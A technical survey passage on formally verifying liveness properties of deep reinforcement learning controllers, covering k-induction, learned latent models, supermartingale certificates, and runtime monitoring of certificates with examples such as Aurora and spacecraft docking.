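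A verifier can check a safety property by searching for an input that makes the network do something forbidden. No single input can violate the liveness property GF good, which requires a run to visit good states infinitely often. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) therefore defines a violation as an infinite run with only finitely many good states, which means that every state is bad from some step onwards. The paper's tool, whiRL 2.0, represents the network and its environment by a relation T, where T(x, x′) means that x′ can follow x once the network has acted.

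In a finite system, a run that stays bad forever must eventually repeat a state, so it contains a cycle of bad states. Bounded model checking looks for that cycle by having the verifier search for a sequence of k states that starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation T and ends in a state it has already visited, with only bad states in between. The robot that waits in the seventh cell produces such a cycle immediately, because its next state is the same cell. Any cycle found this way is a real violation, since the system could repeat it forever.

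Finding no cycle for one value of k does not rule out a longer one. In a continuous system, a violation may contain no cycle. For example, a robot that covers half the remaining distance to the station at every step never arrives and never returns to the same position.

### Proving that bad stretches end

To prove that no violation exists, whiRL 2.0 uses k-induction. It asks whether k bad states can follow each other anywhere in the system, including in places that the agent may never reach:

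$$\exists x_1,\ldots,x_k:\quad \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i,x_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \neg\,\text{good}(x_i)$$

If the verifier proves that no such sequence exists, every stretch of k states contains a good one, so good states occur infinitely often. The proof replaces "infinitely often" with a stronger property, the deadline "at least once every k steps". Nobody has to choose this deadline before training, because the tool alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising k until one succeeds or time runs out.

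If the verifier finds k bad states in a row, the property may still hold, because the agent may never enter the first of them. A run that starts in the stuck state stays bad forever, so k-induction fails for every k, even if the network always takes the corridor at the junction. The user must first prove that the robot never gets stuck, and then exclude the stuck state from the query. Then k = 31 is enough, because there are only 30 other bad states (the junction, the 20 corridor cells and nine cells of the loop) and the robot passes through each at most once before reaching the station.

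The relation T records which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. If the corridor has the door that opens on one attempt in a thousand, the robot still gets through with probability 1, but T also allows a run in which the door never opens, so k-induction cannot prove GF station. The method works only if the property holds on every possible run, which is stricter than requiring it to hold with probability 1. Marzari and colleagues' definition of temporal-logic verification is equally strict, since a policy fails if even one run violates the property.

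Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) acknowledge in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* that their tool cannot handle random or unknown environments when a property spans several steps. Their liveness query searches for a sequence of bad states whose last state differs from all the earlier ones. Ruling out such sequences proves liveness only if a separate search has excluded shorter cycles.

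They report proofs that the agent always reaches its target eventually in two standard nonlinear control problems, using networks with two layers of 20 neurons. They also developed a training method that uses verification results to adjust the reward, but networks trained the ordinary way passed the same two liveness checks. Their method made more difference to safety, where those networks failed several checks.

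### A congestion controller

The main liveness results for whiRL 2.0 concern Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Aurora takes 30 inputs, three measurements for each of the last ten rate changes. It has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and a single output. A positive output raises the rate and a negative output lowers it.

Amir, Schapira and Katz proved two properties that an earlier version of the tool could not:

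- If conditions stay excellent, with little delay and no lost data, Aurora eventually raises the rate. The proof succeeded with k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If conditions stay poor, with data leaving the sender at least twice as fast as it arrives, Aurora eventually lowers the rate. This needed k = 5 and about 4.5 hours on a desktop computer.

The first proof shows that Aurora never makes two decisions in a row without raising the rate under excellent conditions. It can still make a single bad decision, and earlier work had found that it sometimes lowers the rate in these conditions. The second proof took much longer, partly because the query contains one copy of the network for each of the k steps. To reduce the search, Amir and colleagues used the fact that consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements.

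These proofs assume very little about the internet. The verifier lets each new measurement take any value in the stated range, so the proofs cover every computer network that produces such measurements. But they only cover how Aurora responds while conditions stay in that range. They don't show that conditions will stay there or that data will arrive at a reasonable speed.

The other two case studies involved only safety properties. One was Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video. Every download ends after finitely many steps, so there was no liveness property to check. A safety proof with k = 1 took about 20 minutes.

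### A spacecraft that sometimes moves away

Reaching a physical target is harder to prove, because the verifier has to account for the motion as well as the network's decisions. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) studies a spacecraft that should dock with another in two dimensions. The natural proof would show that the distance between them falls by at least some fixed amount ε every k steps. Since distance cannot fall below 0, the spacecraft would have to arrive.

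However, the distance does not always fall. With the original controller, which had two layers of 256 neurons, the spacecraft could start less than a metre from the target and move steadily away for many steps before turning back. Verification was slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k the researchers tried.

They therefore trained a new controller that would be easier to verify. It had two layers of 20 neurons and learned from starting positions within 5 metres instead of 150. They rewarded it for reducing the distance to the target, measured as |x| + |y|, which suits the verifier better than straight-line distance. Even then the distance did not always fall, so they proved a weaker property: after k steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least ε. Speed cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually move towards the target.

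On each axis, the proof covers positions up to 25 metres from the target and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second. The researchers divided this space into 71 regions and raised k separately in each. The values of k that worked ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and the total was just under four hours. Regions near the target were the hardest.

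This result does not show that the spacecraft docks. On an elongated orbit around the target, its speed would fall on the way out and its distance would fall on the way back, so it could satisfy the property forever without docking. A proof of docking would also have to show that once the spacecraft starts approaching, it keeps getting closer. Mandal and colleagues leave this to future work. The argument also assumes that the spacecraft stays within the region covered by the proof.

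They also divided the space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some position in the first could lead to some position in the second. If the arrows form no cycles and none leads out of the grid, the spacecraft must reach the target. But they kept finding cycles, even after making the cells smaller. A cycle may not match any real path, because the position where one arrow enters a cell may differ from the position where the next arrow leaves it. A certificate function trained together with the controller did prove docking.

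All these attempts used known equations that approximate the spacecraft's motion, with no random disturbances. A verifier can also use a relation T that allows responses beyond those of the real environment, and any liveness proof still holds for the real environment. But the additional responses may allow runs that never reach the target, which would make the proof impossible.

### Checking a learned model

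If nobody has a model of the environment, a program can learn one from samples and check that instead. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez introduced a method for this in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) and improved it in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023). The later version works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy and record its transitions.
2. Train an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits. Some of the bits are exact copies of the state's labels.
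3. Learn transition probabilities and rewards for the bit strings, which gives a finite "latent" model.
4. Train a simpler policy that sees only the bit strings but behaves much like the original.
5. Estimate how far the latent model is from the real environment, and check the simpler policy in the latent model.

The guarantee applies to the simpler policy, so that is the one to run on the robot. In the experiments, the simpler policy generally earned about as much reward as the original network.

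Two average errors measure the quality of the latent model. $L_R$ is the average error in the reward. $L_P$ is the average distance between the real and the predicted distribution of the next bit string. Both averages are over the states that the simpler policy visits in the long run, and sampling gives upper limits on them that hold with high probability. The average difference in behaviour between a real state and its bit string is then at most

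$$\frac{L_R+\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

"Difference in behaviour" means the largest difference in value over a family of discounted properties, which includes discounted versions of reaching a goal, staying safe and GF station. The bound does not cover the undiscounted formulas, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a latent model of the corner-cutting robot is perfect except that it leaves out the fall. A lap takes ten steps and carries a one-in-a-million risk of falling, so the model's average error is about one in ten million per step. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.00001. The model is almost exactly right about discounted properties, but it gives GF station a probability of 1 when the true probability is 0.

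In practice, the bounds are too loose even for discounted properties. The last column of the table applies the formula to the error limits that Delgrange and colleagues reported for γ = 0.99:

| Environment | Latent states | Limit on $L_R$ | Limit on $L_P$ | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 |
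| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 |

All these bounds are far above 1, so they do not constrain a probability. A bound of 0.01 at the same γ would require an $L_P$ of about 0.0001, more than a thousand times smaller than the best value in the table. The latent models may be much more accurate than the bounds guarantee. For LunarLander, the check gave a discounted failure probability of 0.07, which may well be close to the true value, but the bound does not establish that.

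The bound is also an average, so it can hide large errors in rarely visited states. Delgrange and colleagues give a second bound for any two states that share a bit string, which divides by how often the policy visits each state. If the policy visits one of them a millionth of the time, the bound is at least a million times larger.

This method needs only samples from the environment or a simulator, but it assumes that the agent keeps returning to every part of the environment. Restarting the agent after each episode can make this true, but it also frees a robot that is stuck. With restarts, even a robot that always takes the shortcut visits the station infinitely often. The experiments therefore checked whether the agent fails before the episode ends and a restart occurs.

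More recent work has not removed these limits. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes current estimates of model error as conservative and notes that they often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. For example, a warehouse robot's model might predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the agent explores and marking such routes as uncertified until there is enough data. Two recent methods are steps in this direction. One, from 2025, combines separately learned policies with formal guarantees. The other, Deep SPI (2026), uses a learned model to guarantee that a new policy is no worse than the old one.

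Delgrange also recommends writing tasks in a discounted logic, which allows PAC guarantees that are impossible for LTL in general. The formula, the reward and the error bound would then all use the same discounting. But a discounted "eventually" gives less credit for arriving late, so at γ = 0.99 even a correct check would rank the shortcut above the corridor.

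## Proving liveness with supermartingale certificates

A k-induction proof fails if any possible run avoids the station, however improbable that run is. Supermartingale certificates account for probabilities. Each certificate assigns a number to every state, and the number falls on average wherever the agent still has to make progress. Checking this condition one step at a time can prove that a liveness property holds with probability 1, even when there are infinitely many states.

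### Ranking functions

The idea comes from proofs that computer programs stop. Suppose each pass through a program's loop subtracts 1 from a positive whole number n, and the program stops when n reaches 0. n cannot decrease forever without reaching 0, so the program stops. A quantity like n, which cannot fall below 0 and decreases by at least a fixed amount in every pass, is called a ranking function.

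In a random system a step can go the wrong way, so a ranking function may not exist. According to Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan solved this problem with ranking supermartingales, which only have to fall on average. A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function W on states such that, for some fixed ε > 0 and every state s outside the target,

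$$\mathbb{E}\left[W(s') \mid s\right] \le W(s) - \varepsilon,$$

where s′ is the next state. From a state s, the system then reaches the target within W(s)/ε steps on average, because otherwise the expected value of W would fall below 0. A finite average means that the system reaches the target with probability 1.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 further away with probability 1/4. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the distance is a ranking supermartingale, and the robot reaches the target in at most 2,000 steps on average.

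A supermartingale certificate easily handles the corridor door that opens on one attempt in a thousand, where k-induction failed. Let W be 1,000 in front of the door and 0 behind it. After one attempt, the expected value of W is 0.999 × 1,000 = 999, a decrease of 1.

### Streett supermartingales

Ranking supermartingales prove that an event happens at least once. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends them to all ω-regular properties, which include all of LTL. It uses a deterministic Streett automaton to track the formula instead of an LDBA, because an LDBA's jumps are nondeterministic choices, which standard supermartingale theory does not cover.

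A Streett pair (A, B) requires the run to visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For GF station, A contains every state and B contains the station. For FG up, A contains the states where the pendulum is down, and B is empty. A Streett supermartingale for a pair consists of a set I of product states and a function W on I that meet these conditions:

- I is an invariant: the run starts in I and never leaves it.
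- W is never negative on I.
- In states that are in A but not in B, W falls in expectation by at least a fixed ε > 0.
- In states in B, W may rise in expectation, but by no more than a fixed amount.
- In all other states of I, W does not rise in expectation.

If the automaton has several pairs, each pair needs its own function.

The 2024 paper uses a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund to prove that these conditions are sufficient, but there is also a more elementary argument. From any state s in I until the run's next visit to B, W never rises in expectation, and each visit to A lowers it by at least ε in expectation, so the expected number of visits to A in that time is at most W(s)/ε. With probability 1, the run therefore either reaches B or visits A only finitely often. The same holds from every later step. If a run visits B only finitely often, applying this just after its last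 visit shows that it also visits A only finitely often.

For the robot that takes the corridor and keeps moving, W can be the number of steps to the station. W decreases by 1 at each step except at the station, where it jumps from 0 to 9 for the next lap. If the robot waits forever in one cell, no W exists, because the next state is the same cell and W would have to be smaller than itself. The corner-cutting robot has no certificate either, because it can fall down the stairwell. The invariant must then include the bottom of the stairwell, where W again cannot decrease. This is true whether the risk of falling is one in a million or one in a trillion.

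The decrease has to be at least a fixed ε. Otherwise a robot that covers half the remaining distance at every step would have a certificate, although it never arrives.

### A worked example

The 2024 paper illustrates the method with a single number x that starts at 100 and changes by

$$x' = 0.5\,x + w,$$

where w is random noise, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The number should settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. The automaton has three states: $q_0$ while x has not settled, $q_1$ once it is in the target range, and $q_2$ if it has dropped below −1. The Streett pair requires the run to visit $q_0$ and $q_2$ only finitely often.

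The invariant allows x ≥ −0.2 in $q_0$, allows x between −0.2 and 0.9 in $q_1$, and excludes $q_2$. We can check this using the largest and smallest possible noise. For example, if x is between −0.2 and 0.9, the next x is between −0.2 and 0.55, so a run in $q_1$ stays there.

The certificate is W = x + 1 in $q_0$ and W = 0 in $q_1$. There are three cases to check:

1. In $q_0$ with x ≥ 1, the automaton stays in $q_0$. The noise averages 0, so the expected next value is 0.5x + 1. This is at least 0.5 below x + 1.
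2. In $q_0$ with x < 1, the automaton moves to $q_1$, where W is 0. Since x is at least −0.2, W was at least 0.8, so it falls by more than 0.5.
3. In $q_1$, W stays at 0.

With ε = 0.5, these checks prove that x settles with probability 1. They also bound the expected number of steps in $q_0$ by 101/0.5 = 202. This bound is loose, since x falls below 1 after seven steps.

A program can also find the certificate in this example. It represents W as a linear function of x for each automaton state and turns the conditions into inequalities on the unknown coefficients. With a known invariant and a fixed controller, piecewise linear problems of this kind reduce to linear programming. If the program also has to find the invariant and the controller, the inequalities become nonlinear and much harder to solve.

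### Turning a value function into a proof

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which changes as the agent makes progress. If an agent earns reward at the station, the value rises as the agent gets closer, so a constant minus the value falls. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues prove that this difference is a Streett supermartingale if the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and meets some further conditions. They offer two reward designs.

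The first design pays 1 per step in B, and also in any state from which the run will never visit A or B again. With an ordinary discount factor γ below 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^{\pi}(s).$$

The theorem assumes that I is an invariant and that, from every state in I, the run reaches a rewarded state with probability 1. It also assumes that the expected time to reach one from any state in A outside B is at most some fixed number H. This bound provides the fixed ε, because a state's value rises only slightly per step when the reward is far away.

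For GF station, this design gives a reward of 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere. This is the fixed reward with a constant discount factor, which can lead a learner to prefer a gamble over certain success. That bias does no harm here because the value function describes a single policy that has already been chosen. The same reward works with an LDBA if the policy chooses the jumps. For other Streett pairs, the designer has to know from which states the policy will never visit A or B again, which Abate and colleagues say is generally unrealistic to compute.

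Their second design needs only the formula. It pays $r_B$ in B, charges a penalty $r_A$ in the rest of A, and gives 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is γ in states with a nonzero reward or penalty and 1 in all others. The certificate is $r_B/(1-\gamma) - V^{\pi}(s)$. Here H has to bound the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B, and the reward has to be large enough compared with the penalty:

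$$\frac{r_B}{r_A} \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^{H+1}} - 1\right).$$

With γ = 0.99 and H = 7, the ratio must be at least 8.4. Abate and colleagues use 10 for the shrinking number. The drawback is that the undiscounted steps weaken contraction, as they do in eventual discounting.

For GF station, the two designs give the same certificate up to scale. Every state is in A or B, so γ applies everywhere. With a penalty of 1, the second reward at each step is $r_B + 1$ times the first, minus 1, so the second W is $r_B + 1$ times the first.

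### Sixteen policies on a grid

Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with walls and holes. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. They chose eight formulas that cover every class of the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy, including GF b and GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬hole. For each formula, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not.

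They knew all the probabilities, so they computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations and then checked the certificate conditions in every reachable product state. All eight satisfying policies passed, and the other eight failed. The model checker PRISM independently computed a satisfaction probability of 1 for each policy in the first group and between 0.02 and 0.83 for those in the second.

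The experiment confirms the theorems, but only on problems that PRISM can solve without a certificate. The method would be more useful for continuous states, where exhaustive checking is impossible and a network would have to approximate the value function. Abate and colleagues leave this extension to future work. They write that no existing method learns certificates for ω-regular properties from data, and as of December 2026 no neural version of their method seems to have appeared.

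### How accurate the network has to be

Any function that meets the certificate conditions in every state of the invariant is a valid certificate, whether it comes from a theorem, a badly trained network or a guess. An imperfect network can therefore give an exact guarantee. If its errors are too large, the check fails instead of producing a false proof.

To see how large the errors can be, suppose a network's estimate of W is wrong by at most e in any state. The estimate for the current state may be too low by e and the expected estimate for the next state too high by e, so the decrease shrinks by at most 2e. For the first design, Abate and colleagues prove that the decrease is at least

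$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H-1}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and H = 7, this is about 0.0094, so errors below about 0.0047 cannot destroy the certificate. The values can be as high as 100, so the network has to be accurate to about one part in 21,000. (These tolerances, including those in the table, are worked calculations and not results from the paper.)

| γ | Largest possible value | Tolerated error, H = 7 | As a share of the largest value | Tolerated error, H = 200 | As a share of the largest value |
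|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.022 | 0.56% | below $10^{-25}$ | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.27% | $4\times10^{-11}$ | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0047 | 0.0047% | 0.00068 | 0.00068% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00005% | 0.00041 | 0.00004% |

A learner needs γ close to 1 to rank slow but safe routes correctly. A certificate doesn't rank routes, so it can use any γ between 0 and 1. For example, a policy trained with γ = 0.999 can be evaluated with γ = 0.75. However, too low a value works poorly when the station is far away.

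The tolerances in the table are smaller than necessary for GF station, because the lower bound on the decrease counts only the next visit. If the expected wait is at most seven steps from every state, visits recur and the value at the station is at least $1/(1-\gamma^8)$, or about 12.9 at γ = 0.99. The decrease is then at least 0.12, so the network can be wrong by 0.06. The expected number of steps to the station would tolerate larger errors as a certificate, up to almost 0.5, because it falls by exactly 1 per step and never exceeds 7. But it would have to be learned without discounting.

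These are worst-case limits. A network that overestimates every value by 50 can still pass if we add a constant to keep W nonnegative, because only the differences in value between successive states matter.

For formulas other than GF goals, there may be no margin. Outside A and B, W must not rise in expectation, but in both designs the true W can be constant there, so even a tiny error in the learned W can break this condition. In the example of the shrinking number, the program could avoid this by setting W to 0 throughout $q_1$ instead of learning it.

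### Training and checking neural certificates

Instead of approximating a value function, one can obtain a neural certificate by training a network directly on the certificate conditions and having a verifier look for states where it breaks them. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) describes a line of work that alternates between these two steps. In 2022, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues used neural supermartingales to prove the stability of random systems. In 2023, Žikelić and colleagues covered reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent must reach a target without entering an unsafe region.

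Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied such a loop to the docking spacecraft. Their model has no randomness, so the certificate V has to fall in every step and not just on average. It must meet three conditions for some thresholds α > β:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
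- Wherever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not docked, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

A spacecraft that starts in a state where V is at most β can then never reach an unsafe state, and it must eventually dock because V is bounded below.

The loop trains the controller and the certificate together until they meet all the conditions on the training data. Then the neural-network verifier Marabou searches for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the program adds nearby states to the data and trains again. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no such state exists, or after 12 hours. Both networks were small, with two layers of 20 neurons in the controller and two layers of 30 in the certificate.

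Mandal and colleagues ran the loop five times for each of five starting regions, which are squares centred on the target and range from ±1 to ±5 metres in each coordinate. The basic method succeeded in only one of the 25 runs, for the smallest region. They then fixed the values of V in the docked and unsafe states in advance, so that the network didn't have to learn them. With this change, all five runs succeeded at ±2 metres and two of five succeeded at ±3, but every run for the larger regions timed out.

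They chained certificates to cover more distant starting positions. The first controller docks the spacecraft from nearby. The second only has to bring it into the region that the first certificate covers, and each later controller brings it into the region covered by the previous certificate. Building a chain of five that covered ±11 metres took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage.

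This is a full proof of docking, whereas the k-induction proof for a similar controller covered ±25 metres but not docking itself. However, the full proof implies an extremely loose deadline. With ε = $10^{-7}$, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, while most of the controllers that Mandal and colleagues simulated docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

Random systems are harder to verify because the verifier has to bound an average over all possible next states. One approach checks the decrease at one point in each cell of a grid and limits how much it can vary within the cell. Suppose the decrease is at least 0.0094 at every checked point and varies by at most h within a cell of side h. The cells can then be at most 0.0094 wide, so a unit length needs about 107 of them. That is about 11,000 cells in two dimensions, 130 million in four and 1.5 trillion in six.

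The cell-based models of continuous environments had the same problem with dimension, and they also needed smaller cells for longer deadlines. Checking a certificate involves only a single step, so one fixed grid is enough for an infinite run.

### Probabilities below 1

At the junction without a corridor, the robot can only take the shortcut, and no policy satisfies GF station with probability 1. Two papers from 2025 introduced certificates for such cases. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) covers properties that do not depend on any finite initial part of the run, such as GF station. It proves that every such property has a "stochastic invariant", a set that the run leaves with only limited probability, which gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the property. In finite systems the best such bound equals the true probability, and in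 general the bound can come as close to it as desired.

In the shortcut example, let a function equal 0.1 at the junction, 0 on the loop and 1 in the stuck state. The function is nonnegative and never rises in expectation, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1 from the junction with probability at most 0.1. The robot therefore avoids the stuck state with probability at least 0.9. When it does, we can use the number of steps to the station to prove that it keeps returning there.

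Henzinger and colleagues likewise combine a safety certificate with a liveness certificate, but they use an LDBA and let the controller choose the jumps. Their main example is a number x that starts between 2 and 3 and changes by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. If x ever exceeds 100, it freezes. The formula is GF (x ≤ 0), which cannot be proved to hold with probability 1 because x has a small chance of freezing.

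Their safety function is −9 + (5/16)x. It starts below −8, falls by 5/32 per step on average and varies by less than 1 per step, depending on the noise. By a known inequality, it reaches 0 with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-8\cdot 8\cdot \tfrac{5}{32}\right) = e^{-10} \approx 0.00005.$$

So x stays below 28.8 with probability at least 0.99995, and the liveness function proves that the walk satisfies the formula if x stays below that bound. The program took 27 seconds to find a certificate that the formula holds with probability at least 0.9999. It solved ten other tasks on two versions of this walk, taking between 0.35 seconds and three minutes each.

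The walk suits the method because x drifts towards minus infinity. By definition, the safety function must keep falling by a fixed amount while the run stays in the safe set. No function can do that on a ten-cell patrol loop, because its value in each cell would have to be lower after every lap. This type of certificate therefore cannot prove that the patrolling robot has any positive probability of success, even though its task is simpler. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are incomplete, meaning that a property can hold even when no certificate for it exists.

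### True properties without a certificate

Streett supermartingales are also incomplete. In the lending casino described by Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever, so FG debt holds with probability 1. However, the expected time for a solvent gambler to fall into debt is infinite. A Streett supermartingale would bound the expected number of solvent rounds by W/ε, which is finite, so none exists for this example.

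Abate and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kura and Unno that a Streett supermartingale exists if and only if the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite. This condition always holds in a finite system that satisfies the formula with probability 1, so incompleteness matters only for infinite systems.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues found certificates without this gap for systems with countably many states. They break each Streett pair into simpler claims about absorbing regions, which a run cannot leave once it enters. One claim is that a region is absorbing, and another is that the run enters such a region with probability 1. Complete proof rules for the second kind of claim already existed for these state spaces, and they work even when the average time to reach the region is infinite. Every ω-regular property that holds with probability 1 therefore has a certificate.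 For properties that hold with lower probability, there are certificates with bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability.

The breakdown into regions also works for continuous states, but the complete rules do not yet cover them. Completeness guarantees only that a certificate exists, without providing a practical way to find one.

### Needing a model

Checking an expected decrease requires knowing the transition probabilities. Akshay and colleagues asked whether samples could replace this knowledge when the policy is fixed and the system is finite. They proved that no algorithm can reliably learn a ranking supermartingale, or check a given candidate, from a number of samples that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and the permitted chance of error.

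The only transition that makes progress may be so rare that the samples do not contain it, and without that transition there is no valid certificate. The same obstacle makes "eventually" formulas unlearnable with a PAC guarantee.

A known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities removes this obstacle. The learner estimates the transition probabilities, computes the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model, and uses this number as W. W falls by exactly 1 per step in the estimated model, and it still falls in the real system if the estimates are accurate enough. Akshay and colleagues give an explicit condition for this, and in their experiments the certificate often remained valid even when the condition was not met.

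Suppose the estimated probability of every one-step event is within d of the true probability, and W never exceeds 30, as for the robot in the corridor. Then the expected next value of W is wrong by at most 30d, so W still falls in expectation if d is below 1/30.

The invariant allows no such inaccuracy. If a model leaves out the corner-cutting robot's fall, its probabilities are off by only one in a million, but the real robot can leave the set of states where the certificate has been checked. Abate and colleagues assume the invariant is given and describe finding one as a standard challenge outside the scope of their work. If the robot's building changes, even a correct invariant and correct probabilities may become wrong, so Giacobbe and colleagues propose testing the expected decrease statistically after deployment.

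## Enforcing and monitoring liveness while an agent runs

A program that runs alongside the agent can check what happens and sometimes replace the agent's actions. This works for safety properties, because the program can stop a robot at the edge of a pit or at least report that it fell in. But no finite record violates GF station, so a monitor that receives only labels can never report a violation. Giacobbe and colleagues note that ordinary monitors can therefore cover only safety properties, and that monitors which forecast future states cover only finite horizons.

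Designers use three substitutes for liveness: a deadline, a certificate whose decrease the monitor checks during the run, and a fallback controller that takes over when progress stalls.

### Deadlines

"Visit the station at least once every 30 steps" is a safety property, and any run that satisfies it also satisfies GF station. A robot that takes the corridor and keeps moving meets this deadline, since it needs at most 30 steps for its first visit and ten for each lap after that. A robot that waits forever misses it after 30 steps. The robot that prefers waiting and acts at random 1% of the time almost always does too, although it satisfies GF station with probability 1.

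A longer deadline doesn't always solve this. Suppose the patrol loop has a door that opens on one attempt in a thousand, and the monitor allows 10,000 attempts per lap. The robot exceeds this limit on about one lap in 22,000, so the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1. Deadlines that grow from lap to lap can make a false alarm unlikely. If the monitor allows 3,500 + 2,000 ln n attempts on lap n, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is just under 5%. A robot that meets all these deadlines still visits the station infinitely often. But choosing them requires knowing a lower bound on the probability that the door opens.

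### Testing a certificate during the run

A monitor can test whether a supermartingale certificate falls on average without waiting for the good event. In a deterministic environment, one step is enough to detect a failure. For example, if the certificate is the number of steps to the station, it doesn't fall when the robot waits. In a random environment, a single rise may be due to chance, so Giacobbe and colleagues have the monitor accumulate evidence by betting.

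The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step, it stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on the certificate falling by less than it should. After seeing the next state, it computes a score W by subtracting the largest average change allowed from the certificate's actual change, then dividing the result by a bound that keeps W at −1 or above. It then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. If the certificate is valid, the expected wealth cannot grow, however the monitor chooses its stakes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole run, however long it is.

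In the example of the robot that slips back on one step in four, the certificate is its distance to the target. A forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4. With a fixed stake of one half, the monitor's wealth is multiplied by 0.875 after a forward step and by 1.375 after a slip, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the ground becomes more slippery and the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

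An alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but the agent may still succeed. If a slope in the middle of the route raises the probability of slipping to a maximum of 0.9, the distance to the target is no longer a valid certificate. The robot still arrives with probability 1, although it may take an extremely long time. If the robot always slips at the steepest point, it never arrives. The monitor may raise an alarm in both cases.

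The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate is valid. If the average score is at least 0.01, a bound in the paper guarantees a 95% chance of an alarm only after about 480,000 observations, even if the monitor bets all its initial wealth on a suitable strategy. The monitor also cannot warn of the corner-cutting robot's one-in-a-million fall, because the certificate behaves correctly on every lap before it.

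Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of choosing stakes from past scores: weighting them all equally, favouring recent ones, and favouring those from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm in three control systems after a change in their dynamics:

| System and change | Observations where the certificate fails | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
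| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Favouring nearby states helps when the certificate fails only in some regions, because good behaviour elsewhere would otherwise hide the failure. Detection can still be slow, with a median delay of 732 observations for the building with 12% heating loss and 28,507 for the tanks with the higher burst probability. The methods were also tested on 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates under changed dynamics. When the monitor checked only whether the certificate rises on average, the nearby-state method raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two methods in about 11%.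 The experiments don't test what the agent should do after an alarm, which Giacobbe and colleagues leave to future work.

### A fallback in the corridor

A missed deadline can trigger an action instead of an alarm. Suppose a program counts the robot's consecutive waits in each corridor cell and makes the robot advance after k of them. The robot then spends at most k + 1 steps in each cell, so it crosses the 20 cells in at most 20(k + 1) steps, or 220 for k = 10. It then circles the loop and passes the station on every lap. Every run that enters the corridor therefore satisfies GF station, even if the network ranks waiting above advancing in every cell.

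The program has to detect the corridor, and its designer has to know that advancing leads to the next cell and finally to the loop. Neither the program nor the designer needs the transition probabilities or the network's value estimates. If the corridor has a door that opens with probability 1/1000 on each attempt, the robot tries it at least once every 11 steps, so it gets through with probability 1, after at most 11,000 steps on average.

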